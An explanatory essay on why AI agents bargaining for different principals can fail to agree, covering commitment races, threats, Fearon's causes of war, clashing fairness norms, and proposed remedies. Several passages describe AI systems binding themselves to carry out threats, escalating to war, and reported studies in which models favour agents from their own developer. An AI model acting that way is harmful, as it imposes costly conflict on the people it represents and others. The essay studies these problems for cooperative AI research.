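*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war. In the telescope case from the previous section, the university might ask in good faith for the Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 12.3, and the museum's agent would punish it for asking for more than 10.

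Kokotajlo responds to three objections. The first is that a very intelligent system would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early pushes agents to do so before they know enough. They would all gain from thinking longer, but each gains individually from not waiting. The second objection is that costly fights are rare among people today. He responds that a program can bind itself by changing its code, which people can't do, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He adds that such fights do happen among people, especially when no authority governs them. The third objection is that a system foolish enough to fall for "commit now before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments, and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

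In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a simple defence: avoid predicting the other side until you have made your own commitment. An agent that doesn't know about a demand can't give in to it. Within days, the proposal's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A more modest idea remains, that when two commitments overlap a little, a suitable rule could keep the small conflict from growing into a disaster.

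Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular compromise. In the castings case, any price between $94,500 and $101,500 would give both companies more than the $10,500 each can expect from the race, so both would have a reason to commit to a price in that range instead. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle because it fails if the two agents choose different compromises, and suggests they could commit to a longer bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers.

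Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. The argument seems rather weak for ordinary commerce, since the manufacturer has another supplier and a foundry that commits to an extreme price mostly loses sales. But a company that gives its agent a fixed price limit before the talks, with no way to ask for a new one, has made a commitment of this kind, perhaps without noticing. The limits of $95,000 and $105,000 that prevented the castings deal earlier were such commitments.

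### Threats and refusals

A hard demand can resemble a threat, but it isn't one if the agent would make it even when doing so couldn't influence anyone. If the manufacturer offers $80,000 for a three-week delivery, the foundry's agent refuses because the foundry's other job pays better. It would refuse even if this had no effect on the manufacturer's next offer. If the manufacturer offers $95,000, accepting would leave the foundry $11,000 better off than its other job would. Refusing then makes sense only as a way to get a higher price, so it works like a threat.

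If the foundry refuses $95,000, the manufacturer only falls back to its disagreement point. The foundry could go further and threaten to delay the manufacturer's other orders, which would also hurt the foundry, much as the university threatened to withdraw its staff from the museum's events.

Clifton analyses threats with a simple game. Without a threat, both sides get 0. If the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Carrying out the threat hurts both sides and comes too late to change the target's decision. A threatener that is still free to choose would back down, and a target that knows this would refuse. If two such agents met only once, the threatener would never carry out a threat.

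Clifton gives several reasons why this reassuring result may not hold. The threatener may have committed itself to carrying out the threat, or made backing down worse for itself. It may also carry out a threat to build a reputation, and recover its loss of 2 from later victims who give in more easily. Agents trained on human behaviour may also copy people's habit of rejecting unfair offers. In experiments, people typically reject an unfair share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing, which has the same structure as carrying out a threat.

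The target can also bind itself to refuse every threat. If it is certain to refuse, nobody has a reason to threaten it. But if the threatener has already bound itself to punish refusals, or expects the target to give in, they end up with payoffs of −10 and −2. This is a bargaining failure because both would have preferred no threat. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls it a costly conflict. A target might also mistake an ordinary refusal for extortion, because the two can look the same from outside.

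### Why states go to war although a bargain exists

Political scientists face the same puzzle with war. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states that can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they go to war instead, each loses $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each state on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost states A and B fractions a and b of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b.

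Fearon argued that a rational explanation of war has to show why states can't find a settlement in this range or can't rely on it. It isn't enough that both expect to win. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. But rational states with the same information should agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

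An example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose war would cost state B anything from $0 to $40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows the actual cost. State A, whose own cost is $20, can make a single demand. B would accept a demand of $50 whatever its costs were. But demanding $60 brings A $52.50 on average, even though there is a 25% chance that B's costs are below $10 and it fights. A therefore does best to take that risk. B can announce that it would fight, but it would say so whatever its costs were. Fearon proved for a model of this kind that such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. If war would cost A $40 or more, A would demand only $50. Clifton reports a related result by Fey and Ramsay that when states are unsure of each other's military strength, a settlement that reliably prevents war exists only if war is costly enough.

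Capable agents may prevent some of these wars. Analysts with the same facts can disagree because the world is too complicated for them, and better reasoning would presumably narrow such differences. Fearon suspected that this complexity might cause more disagreements about the odds than private information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of victory because the other side stood firm. But secrets would remain, and AI adds new ones. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can reveal military equipment and the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms run inside it.

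Fearon's other main cause, the inability to commit, doesn't depend on secrets. Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 100 a year, and each year's share is worth 10% less today than the previous year's. All the years together are worth 1,000 today, and the winner of a war takes everything. Each state has an even chance of winning this year, and war costs each of them 100, so B values war at 500 − 100 = 400. Next year, A's chance of winning will rise to 80% and stay there. A could then take all but 10 a year, and B would be no better off fighting. Even if A gives B the full 100 this year, waiting is worth only 190 to B, so B attacks now to avoid those later terms, even if A would never attack. Both would be better off than at war if A could promise B 45 every year forever, which would be worth 450 to B and leave A with 550. But B knows that A could get more by breaking the promise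 next year.

In another version of the commitment problem, striking first brings such a large advantage that each side would break any settlement to get it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal isn't there to retaliate. Clifton notes that AI could shift the balance between attack and defence in computer security and weapons, though the direction is unclear.

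Fearon was less convinced by a third explanation, that some things can't be divided. Two states can't each have half of a throne, but they can usually pay each other, link the issue to other matters or draw lots. Software makes all of this easier. Clifton describes Powell's idea of two countries letting a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets a territory. Each country keeps the chance of winning it would have in a real war, and both avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser still has to hand over the territory rather than fight for it, and Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

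The ability to commit matters most. A program that provably carries out an agreement could support deals that states can't make today, but the same ability would make threats more credible. A promise built into an agent's code also binds its principal only as long as the principal can't replace the agent, which a state usually can.

An agent that knows more but can't commit may harm its principal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which an AI system tells the defender what it has learned. The attacker knows about the system and adjusts, and in some of these games the defender ends up worse off on average than without the system. The defender would do better if the system could commit to staying silent, but once the system has learned something useful, it always has a reason to report it.

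### Where no court can enforce a deal

If the foundry signs for a three-week delivery and then demands more money, the manufacturer can sue. Courts therefore solve much of the commitment problem for the two companies, but not the problem of private information. Clifton points out that the law enforces contracts, but that people typically can't ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Clifton also asks how much outcomes for society would change if everyone could credibly make any commitment they liked. AI systems that can bind themselves by changing their own code may be in roughly that position.

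No court has this kind of power over states. A settlement between them lasts only as long as each side prefers to keep it, which rules out many deals that both would welcome. Leading AI developers in different countries could face the same problem if they agreed to slow down together, because the first to break the agreement might gain a lead that no later penalty could take away.

Clifton's agenda mainly concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargains could grow massively as the parties become more capable. A failed castings contract costs $28,000, while a failed bargain between states with transformative AI could end in a war or in a carried-out threat against whole populations. Clifton expects the parties to deal with each other differently, since they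 may become better at making credible commitments and at predicting each other, and may be able to modify themselves or build successors. AI could also make it harder to be credible in some ways, according to the agenda, for example because machines lack the visible signs of anger that make a person's threats believable.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account of shifting power to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others. No other state could then hold that country to its earlier promises. Rivals that expect this have a reason to attack before it gains that advantage, even if they would happily accept a guaranteed share of the benefits. That estimate is a personal judgement, and history gives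 some reason for caution about the conclusion. Fearon thought that German fears of growing Russian power made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914 but didn't cause the war on their own.

More openness about AI capabilities might help, but it could also alarm a rival that had underestimated how far behind it was. Clifton sees a similar difficulty with commitments. A doomsday device is useful as a threat only if others can see it, but a country that is closely watched may be caught before it finishes building one. The two sides could ask a third party to estimate their chances in a war, but they would first have to agree on whom to trust, which may require another bargain. Clifton also warns that research into credible commitment, one of the agenda's own subjects, could make threats more effective and more common.

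## What goes wrong when developers train the two sides separately?

Two agents trained to follow fairness norms can still fail to agree if their developers choose different norms. Suppose the university's agent is trained on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the museum's on the egalitarian solution. The university's agent asks for a telescope schedule worth 12.3 to the university, which would leave the museum with at most 6.2. The museum's agent asks for one worth 8.3 to the museum, which would leave the university with at most 8.3. No schedule meets both demands, so if neither agent gives way, the telescope stays idle and both sides get nothing.

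Each agent bargains openly for the share set by a rule that treats both parties alike, and it would apply the same rule if it represented the other side. Two copies of the university's agent would agree on (12.3, 6.2), and two copies of the museum's agent would agree on (8.3, 8.3).

Stastny and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement*. It arises when developers separately train agents on norms that recommend different outcomes. The researchers' central claim is that it can stop agents from cooperating with each other even when each one is cooperative, and that the usual ways of training agents to cooperate don't prevent it.

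The reverse mismatch does less damage. If the university's agent had learned the egalitarian rule and the museum's agent the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would ask for 8.3 and 6.2. These demands are compatible, but shared nights would give the parties 10 and 8, so the agents would waste part of the gain unless they then divided what was left over.

### Why symmetric games are easier

Stastny and colleagues sort coordination games by whether the players' interests conflict and whether their positions are interchangeable. Three versions of the concert game illustrate these distinctions. In all three, players who choose different concerts get nothing.

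| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | What fairness norms recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Either concert |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | A coin toss suits all of them |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Different norms, different answers |

A game is *symmetric* if, whenever the payoffs (a, b) are possible, (b, a) is also possible. The players in the symmetric concert game want different concerts, but they can choose by tossing a coin they can both see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. This is acceptable under every *impartial* rule, meaning any rule that gives the same result when the players swap places. Agents with quite different norms could therefore accept the same coin toss, if they have a way to arrange one.

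In the asymmetric game, three reasonable norms lead to different choices. The utilitarian rule selects Bach because it has the larger total, 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky because whoever gets less receives 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution is a coin toss between the two concerts, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of those averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

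Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. Suppose the payoffs are (15, 10) for Bach and (1, 11) for Stravinsky. An impartial rule treats (15, 10) and (10, 15) as equally good, and (10, 15) is better for both players than (1, 11), so no impartial rule would pick Stravinsky. An agent that insisted on Stravinsky would simply be uncooperative.

Money makes many commercial problems symmetric. In the castings case, every split of the gain has a mirror image, so the norms don't conflict. The telescope schedules have no mirror images, because the grant forbids payments. Normative disagreement should therefore matter most where the parties can't compensate each other, but it can still occur in a cash deal. If the manufacturer's agent treats the companies' alternatives as the disagreement point and the foundry's agent doesn't, the first will offer $98,000 and the second will ask for $103,000. Even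 agents that both aim for equal gains can disagree if they estimate those gains differently.

### Experiments with small learning agents

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested their claim on small neural networks that learned simple games from scratch. The main training method was a learned form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating as long as the other player does. The method extends a 2017 algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich.

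The developer first picks a *welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome for both players together. The algorithm then trains a pair of cooperative policies (rules for choosing actions) to maximise that score, and a punishment policy to keep the other player's reward as low as possible. During play, the agent compares the other player's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done. If it detects a betrayal, it switches to the punishment policy and uses simulated play to decide how long to punish.

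Lerer and Peysakhovich had used only the utilitarian sum of rewards. Stastny and colleagues allowed any welfare function, and added one that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. They also tested LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its agents may still settle on an outcome that one norm would favour.

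The agents played four games over many steps:

| Game | Successful cooperation | Payoffs when cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Neither player betrays the other | −3, −3 |
| Coin Game | Each player collects only its own coins | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 or 2, 2 in each round | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Joint coins, with or without compensation | 0, 0 |

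In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. The asymmetric version has joint coins, which both players must step on at the same time to collect, and solo coins, which only the player of the matching colour can take. Always collecting the joint coins produces the largest total but benefits one player more, so a norm that favours equality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a solo coin.

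Stastny and colleagues compared *self-play*, in which an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and *cross-play*, in which it plays with an agent from a separate training run. They scored each pair from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the experiment's norms.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they shared a norm and much worse if they didn't. One pair of LOLA agents might settle on Bach, for instance, and another on Stravinsky. Each pair does well by itself, but players from different pairs can keep going to different concerts and get nothing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 in cross-play with each other and 0.12 with agents whose norm penalised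 inequality.

Every agent knew the other's rewards, so secrecy did not cause these failures. Greed did not cause the failures in the concert game either, since nobody can gain by going to a different concert. There is weaker evidence that agents drift into different norms without anyone choosing them. Almost all the competent LOLA agents in the asymmetric Coin Game learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and mixing those labelled "utilitarian" with the others caused little extra failure. In the concert game, some tit-for-tat agents trained on the utilitarian norm learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those agents.

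The tit-for-tat agents also responded badly to a mismatch. In the concert game, they didn't treat a different choice of concert as betrayal, so they carried on as before. In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent sometimes mistook the other's norm for betrayal and punished it. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a larger version of this conflict, a war in which each system takes the other's idea of fairness for bullying.

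### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with one norm from its set, which it picks at random or by preference.
2. If the other player seems to be following a different norm, the agent draws again from its own set.
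3. If the other player's behaviour looks like betrayal instead, the agent punishes it.

The agent checks whether its opponent is following a different norm before it considers punishment, so an honest disagreement doesn't lead to retaliation. Two agents find a shared norm by trial and error. Suppose both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian norms in the asymmetric concert game, and each draws again at random after every mismatch. They match half the time, so they lose one concert on average before they agree. If both accepted the same ten norms, and each norm recommended a different outcome, they would match one time in ten and lose nine concerts on average. A large set therefore works better if the agent favors the norms its opponent is likely to hold.

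In the concert game experiments, coordination failed only when the two sets of norms did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the utilitarian agent scored 0.12 with an inequality-averse partner and 0.69 with a partner that accepted both norms.

But flexibility has a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts both norms will end up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. The table shows the average payoffs per concert in the asymmetric game, ignoring the few concerts that the agents lose while they look for a match.

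| | Second agent accepts both | Second agent accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of chicken again, because each side gains from stubbornness only if the other is flexible. Accepting a wider set of norms can turn a failure into a deal when the opponent has one fixed norm, so developers have a reason to include more than their favourite. That reason disappears if they expect everyone else's agents to be flexible.

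Stastny and colleagues derive a limit that applies to cleverer agents too. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium when both sides follow it, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the telescope case, the university would get 8.3 if both agents followed the egalitarian rule, so its agent can't get more than that by switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Likewise, the museum would get 6.2 if both followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so its agent can't get more than that by switching to the egalitarian rule. When the university's agent follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the museum's follows the egalitarian one, the university therefore gets at most 8.3 and the museum at most 6.2, although shared nights would bring them 10 and 8. To do better, at least one agent has to give up its equilibrium strategy, and some opponent could then take advantage of it.

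The agents may do much worse than this limit. If each agent permanently punishes any departure from its own norm, each soon sees the other as the offender and punishes it. From then on, neither gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. An agent might soften the tradeoff by rejecting unfair offers only some of the time, but no choice of norms removes it.

### Different developers, different habits

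The 2021 agents were trained only on the game they played. Language models have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about fairness, and they can discuss a principle before they apply it. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, and language models make this much easier to try. But language models from different developers also have different habits, because each developer trains its models differently.

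Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an October 2025 study that put more than 300,000 queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each query forced a choice between values, and each model showed its own pattern of priorities. The study did not test bargaining, so it doesn't show that these differences would keep the models from reaching a deal.

A small test in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) comes closer. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, playing a proposer with greedy beliefs, still offered an even split when the responder was fair or greedy, but kept 89–90% when the responder was selfless. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano differed most from the other three models in how often its games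 ended in acceptance. The paper presents these results only as a rough indication, but Claude's behaviour suggests that a model may not have one fixed norm, since its proposed split depended on the information it had about the other side.

It may also depend on who built the other side. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether five developers' models act with apparent concern for other AI agents. In one test, an agent's jobs exactly filled a shared computing queue. A second agent then arrived and could make no progress unless the first gave up some of its places. xAI's Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so, and the rates at which models gave up places differed by up to 17 percentage points.

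Cassel and colleagues also varied the label that identified the other agent's model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own model families better than others, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged over seven test settings, the gap between a model's treatment of its own family and of other families reached 13 points. A rule that changes with the other agent's developer isn't impartial, so it fails even the minimum standard that ruled out (1, 11) in the concert game, although a model may have good reason to trust a related model that reasons similarly. If negotiating agents had the same bias, two companies might get a worse deal just because they had bought their agents from different suppliers.

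The companies couldn't easily check for this beforehand. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that a developer's published principles don't show how its system weighs them against payoffs and competing interests in strategic settings. The paper recommends measuring the system's preferences with standard economic games, such as the ultimatum game. Instructions may not override the model's habits. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

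### Does a shared model help?

In one recent test, two copies of the same language model bargained about as well as two different models. If separate training caused the trouble, the copies should have done better. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used two leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Terra, as reference sellers. Each took part in 1,152 price negotiations, half of them with a buyer that ran on the same model. Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against itself and 0.513 against the other buyer, and Terra scored 0.503 and 0.504.

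This is good evidence that mixing models does not greatly worsen results in ordinary haggling. It is weaker evidence about the telescope case, because the two sides were bargaining over a price, where an even split satisfies most fairness norms. The scores also measure how well the seller did, so they might not show a change in the buyer's results.

Agents haggling over a price can also make gradual concessions, which makes a shared norm less necessary. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, pairing each model with every other and with itself. The models had clearly different styles. The most successful one opened far above its cost and then made concessions, achieving both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. Its extreme opening demand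 did no harm because, unlike the stubborn agents in the 2021 experiments, it didn't insist on that demand.

Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee a good deal either. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models negotiate a job offer with several terms, so that both sides could gain by trading concessions. Pairs of GPT-5 captured 96% of the possible joint gain, pairs of business students 87%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%. When the researchers added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, the Gemini pairs' share rose to 86%. Two copies of a model presumably share any norms they have, so they probably missed gains more because they negotiated poorly than because they disagreed about norms.

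Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports coordination failures in larger groups of identical agents, in this case swarms of Claude agents. According to Anthropic, the agents work together well when one can use another like a tool, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Agents negotiating for two different companies are in the second situation.

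Copies of the same model may also come to behave differently through experience. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes experiments in which populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central coordination. In related experiments, runs of the same model produced different outcomes, which the researchers attributed to small differences at the start. If two companies rent the same model and each copy builds up its own memory of past deals, the copies might therefore develop different customs, much as separate pairs of LOLA agents settled on different concerts.

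Separately trained agents can get poor results together for reasons other than clashing norms. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested a negotiator that had learned only from isolated negotiations. It made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Training it against rivals prevented that drop, but it then failed because the inputs it received in use differed from those in training. Neither problem involved fairness, and a wider set of norms wouldn't have fixed them.

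### Have language models already learned common human norms?

The best reason to expect less trouble from language models is that they all learn from much the same human writing. A model trained on thousands of arguments about fair shares has probably learned every norm in the telescope case, and it may be able to identify which one the other side is using. That would make it norm-adaptive without special training.

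Some evidence supports this. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research finding that fair bargaining by language models emerges from their initial training on text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models on a bargaining task in which players must divide items without discussing them. Both models behaved much like cooperative players, with high payoffs for both sides, and the larger model was better at avoiding items that the other side also claimed. More reasoning before each choice didn't help, so the models may have relied on a learned sense of which division was obvious.

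But people don't share a single norm. Stastny and colleagues compare normative disagreement to the disputes over fairness that delay international climate agreements, and human writing contains all sides of those disputes. Language models seem to share a preference for equal treatment, but that preference works best in symmetric problems, where the norms hardly conflict.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows how this preference can fail. Two agents' actions together set a price, and the researchers varied how much more one agent valued the outcome than the other. When the difference was small, the agents behaved as if they were equals, even though one could have gained in the short run by acting selfishly. At large differences, both essentially pursued their own advantage, and the change between the two behaviors was sudden. In a game like the telescope case,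 agents could lose their common norm just when the parties' positions are unequal enough that they need one.

Easy agreement can also hide a difference in norms. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same trading game. People made concessions out of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. The paper warns that similar total gains can conceal such differences. An agent that accepts most offers will rarely clash with anyone, but a stubborn opponent can exploit its flexibility.

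Companies have a reason to train that flexibility away. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* also cites an early experiment in which training a negotiator to maximise its own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, although later work largely restored it by changing the order of the training tasks. A company that trains its agent to win better terms could unintentionally have the same effect. It would probably see only an improvement at first, while most other agents still gave way, and would discover the problem when its suppliers trained their agents in the same way.

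## Can a system compromise without being exploited?

A flexible agent is easy to exploit, but an agent that accepts only its own idea of fairness gets nothing when its opponent has a different one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested that an agent could accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair. The other side then gains nothing by exaggerating its idea of a fair share.

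Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always betray each other. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and its opponent 13, because accepting would teach others to ask for 13. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent, because both get more than 8 and the opponent would still have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

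### Turning down some unfair offers

For a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, an agent can apply this principle by leaving its answer partly to chance. In the telescope case, suppose the university's agent proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky schedule, (12.3, 6.2), while the museum's agent considers the egalitarian one, (8.3, 8.3), fair. If the museum's agent accepts with probability p, the university can expect 12.31p. That is less than 8.33 whenever p is below 8.33/12.31, so the museum's agent accepts with a probability just under 0.677. It can treat other proposals the same way:

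| Proposal (university, museum) | Chance of acceptance, just under | University expects | Museum expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8.3, 8.3) | always accepted | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| (10, 8) | 83% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| (12.3, 6.2) | 68% | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| (20, 0) | 42% | 8.3 | 0 |

The university can't expect more than 8.3 whatever its agent asks for, so it has no reason to ask for more than the museum considers fair. If its agent believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and proposes it anyway, the parties still get 8.3 and 4.2 on average, whereas two inflexible agents would get nothing. The telescope stays idle 32% of the time, so the university gets 4.0 less and the museum 2.0 less than if the proposal were simply accepted.

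The museum accepts that loss to influence future proposals. If the university's agent would make the same proposal regardless, the museum would do better to accept it. The rule therefore makes sense only if other agents, or the developers who train them, respond to it. They also have to believe the museum will follow the rule, because once an offer of 6.2 has arrived, the museum always does better by accepting it.

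A refusal must also be final. If the university's agent could repeat a refused offer once, the chance of acceptance would rise to 90% and the university's expected utility to 11.0. Yudkowsky similarly warns that in a market, selling a buyer only half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price doesn't discourage the buyer if another seller makes the same offer.

The calculation also depends on knowing what the deal is worth to the other side. Suppose the foundry considers $98,000 a fair price for the castings and the manufacturer offers $91,000. If the manufacturer's alternative is worth $20,000, it would gain $14,000 at the fair price and $21,000 at the lower one, so the foundry's agent should accept the offer with a probability just under two thirds. But if the alternative is worth $27,000 and the foundry's agent doesn't know it, the gains are only $7,000 and $14,000. At the same acceptance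 probability, the low offer then earns the manufacturer about $9,300 on average, more than the $7,000 it would gain at the fair price.

Other agents' weakness matters too, as a comment on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. If a tenth of all museums had agents that accepted anything, the others would have to lower their chance of accepting (12.3, 6.2) from 68% to 64% to keep the proposal unprofitable. If half of all museums had such agents, the others would have to lower it to 35%. The extra rejections would destroy more value.

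### What if both sides use the rule?

If the museum's agent proposes (8.3, 8.3) instead, the university's agent thinks the museum is asking for too much and accepts about 74% of the time, so each party expects about 6.2. Stuart Armstrong, responding to Yudkowsky, suggested a less wasteful method in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. The museum thinks the university deserves 8.3, and the university thinks the museum deserves 6.2, so the outcome is (8.3, 6.2). The parties could reach it by sharing nights in 77% of weeks, using the telescope only for research in 3%, and leaving it idle in 20%.

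This is at least as good for both as the random refusals, whoever makes the proposal. It is also the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived for agents that follow these two norms. Its weakness is that the university's opinion about fairness affects only what the museum gets, so the university would receive 8.3 even if its agent announced that the museum deserved nothing. Critics of Armstrong's method objected that even a slightly spiteful agent would do this.

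Yudkowsky's version avoids this by lowering the other side's utility each time an agent concedes. An agent might start from (100, 100), then accept (98, 99), then (96, 98), where the first number is its own utility. In the telescope case, suppose each agent reduces what it allows the other by 0.1 for every unit it receives below its own fair share. The outcome becomes about (8.1, 5.7). Both agents get a little less than under Armstrong's method, but an agent that exaggerates its fair share now also loses by doing so.

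*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turned the idea into a theorem. Each player chooses a strategy, which gives the probability of each of its actions, and an outcome lists every player's strategy. Each player has a *fair set*, the outcomes in which, by its own standard, it isn't exploited. From the outcomes that are in every player's fair set, the bargaining procedure picks one that it can't improve for one player without making another worse off.

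The fair sets could easily have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts them. Each player must have a function fᵢ that assigns to every outcome x a set of strategies acceptable to that player, and x is fair to the player exactly when the player's strategy in x, written xᵢ, belongs to fᵢ(x). The set fᵢ(x) must never be empty and must include every mixture of the strategies in it. A continuity condition also requires that if a sequence of acceptable choices approaches a limit, the limit is acceptable too. Roughly, whatever the others do, each player has some response that keeps it from feeling exploited, and its standards don't change abruptly.

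Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one outcome that satisfies every player. Of these outcomes, Garrabrant keeps the ones that are best for the first player, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the second, and so on. Any change to a remaining outcome that helps one player would hurt another or fall outside someone's fair set.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each think they should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player lowers the most it will let the other get, starting from 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, although full cooperation would have given them 1 each. So the outcome is efficient only among those that both players consider fair.

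The theorem also doesn't require anyone's idea of fairness to be reasonable. Garrabrant notes that a player may consider it fair to exploit others, and that against a player who always cooperates, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice between efficient outcomes. The procedure is far from being working software. It suits agents that can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the device.

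### Safe Pareto improvements

All these rules waste part of the gain to discourage exploitation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) instead let the agents bargain as they would have anyway and make it less harmful when they fail to agree.

They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

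| Aliceland \ Bobbesia | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and get −3 each.

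The parliaments can instead tell the commissions not to raise an army, and to treat both demanding the desert as worth −3 to each country, although without armies it is really worth 1. The commissions then choose between demanding and yielding, with the same four pairs of payoffs as in the top left of the table. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without an army, and their countries get 1 each instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

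A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. If Π(G) is the outcome when the agents play game G, then a new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G when every principal's true utility from Π(G′) is certain to be at least as high as from Π(G).

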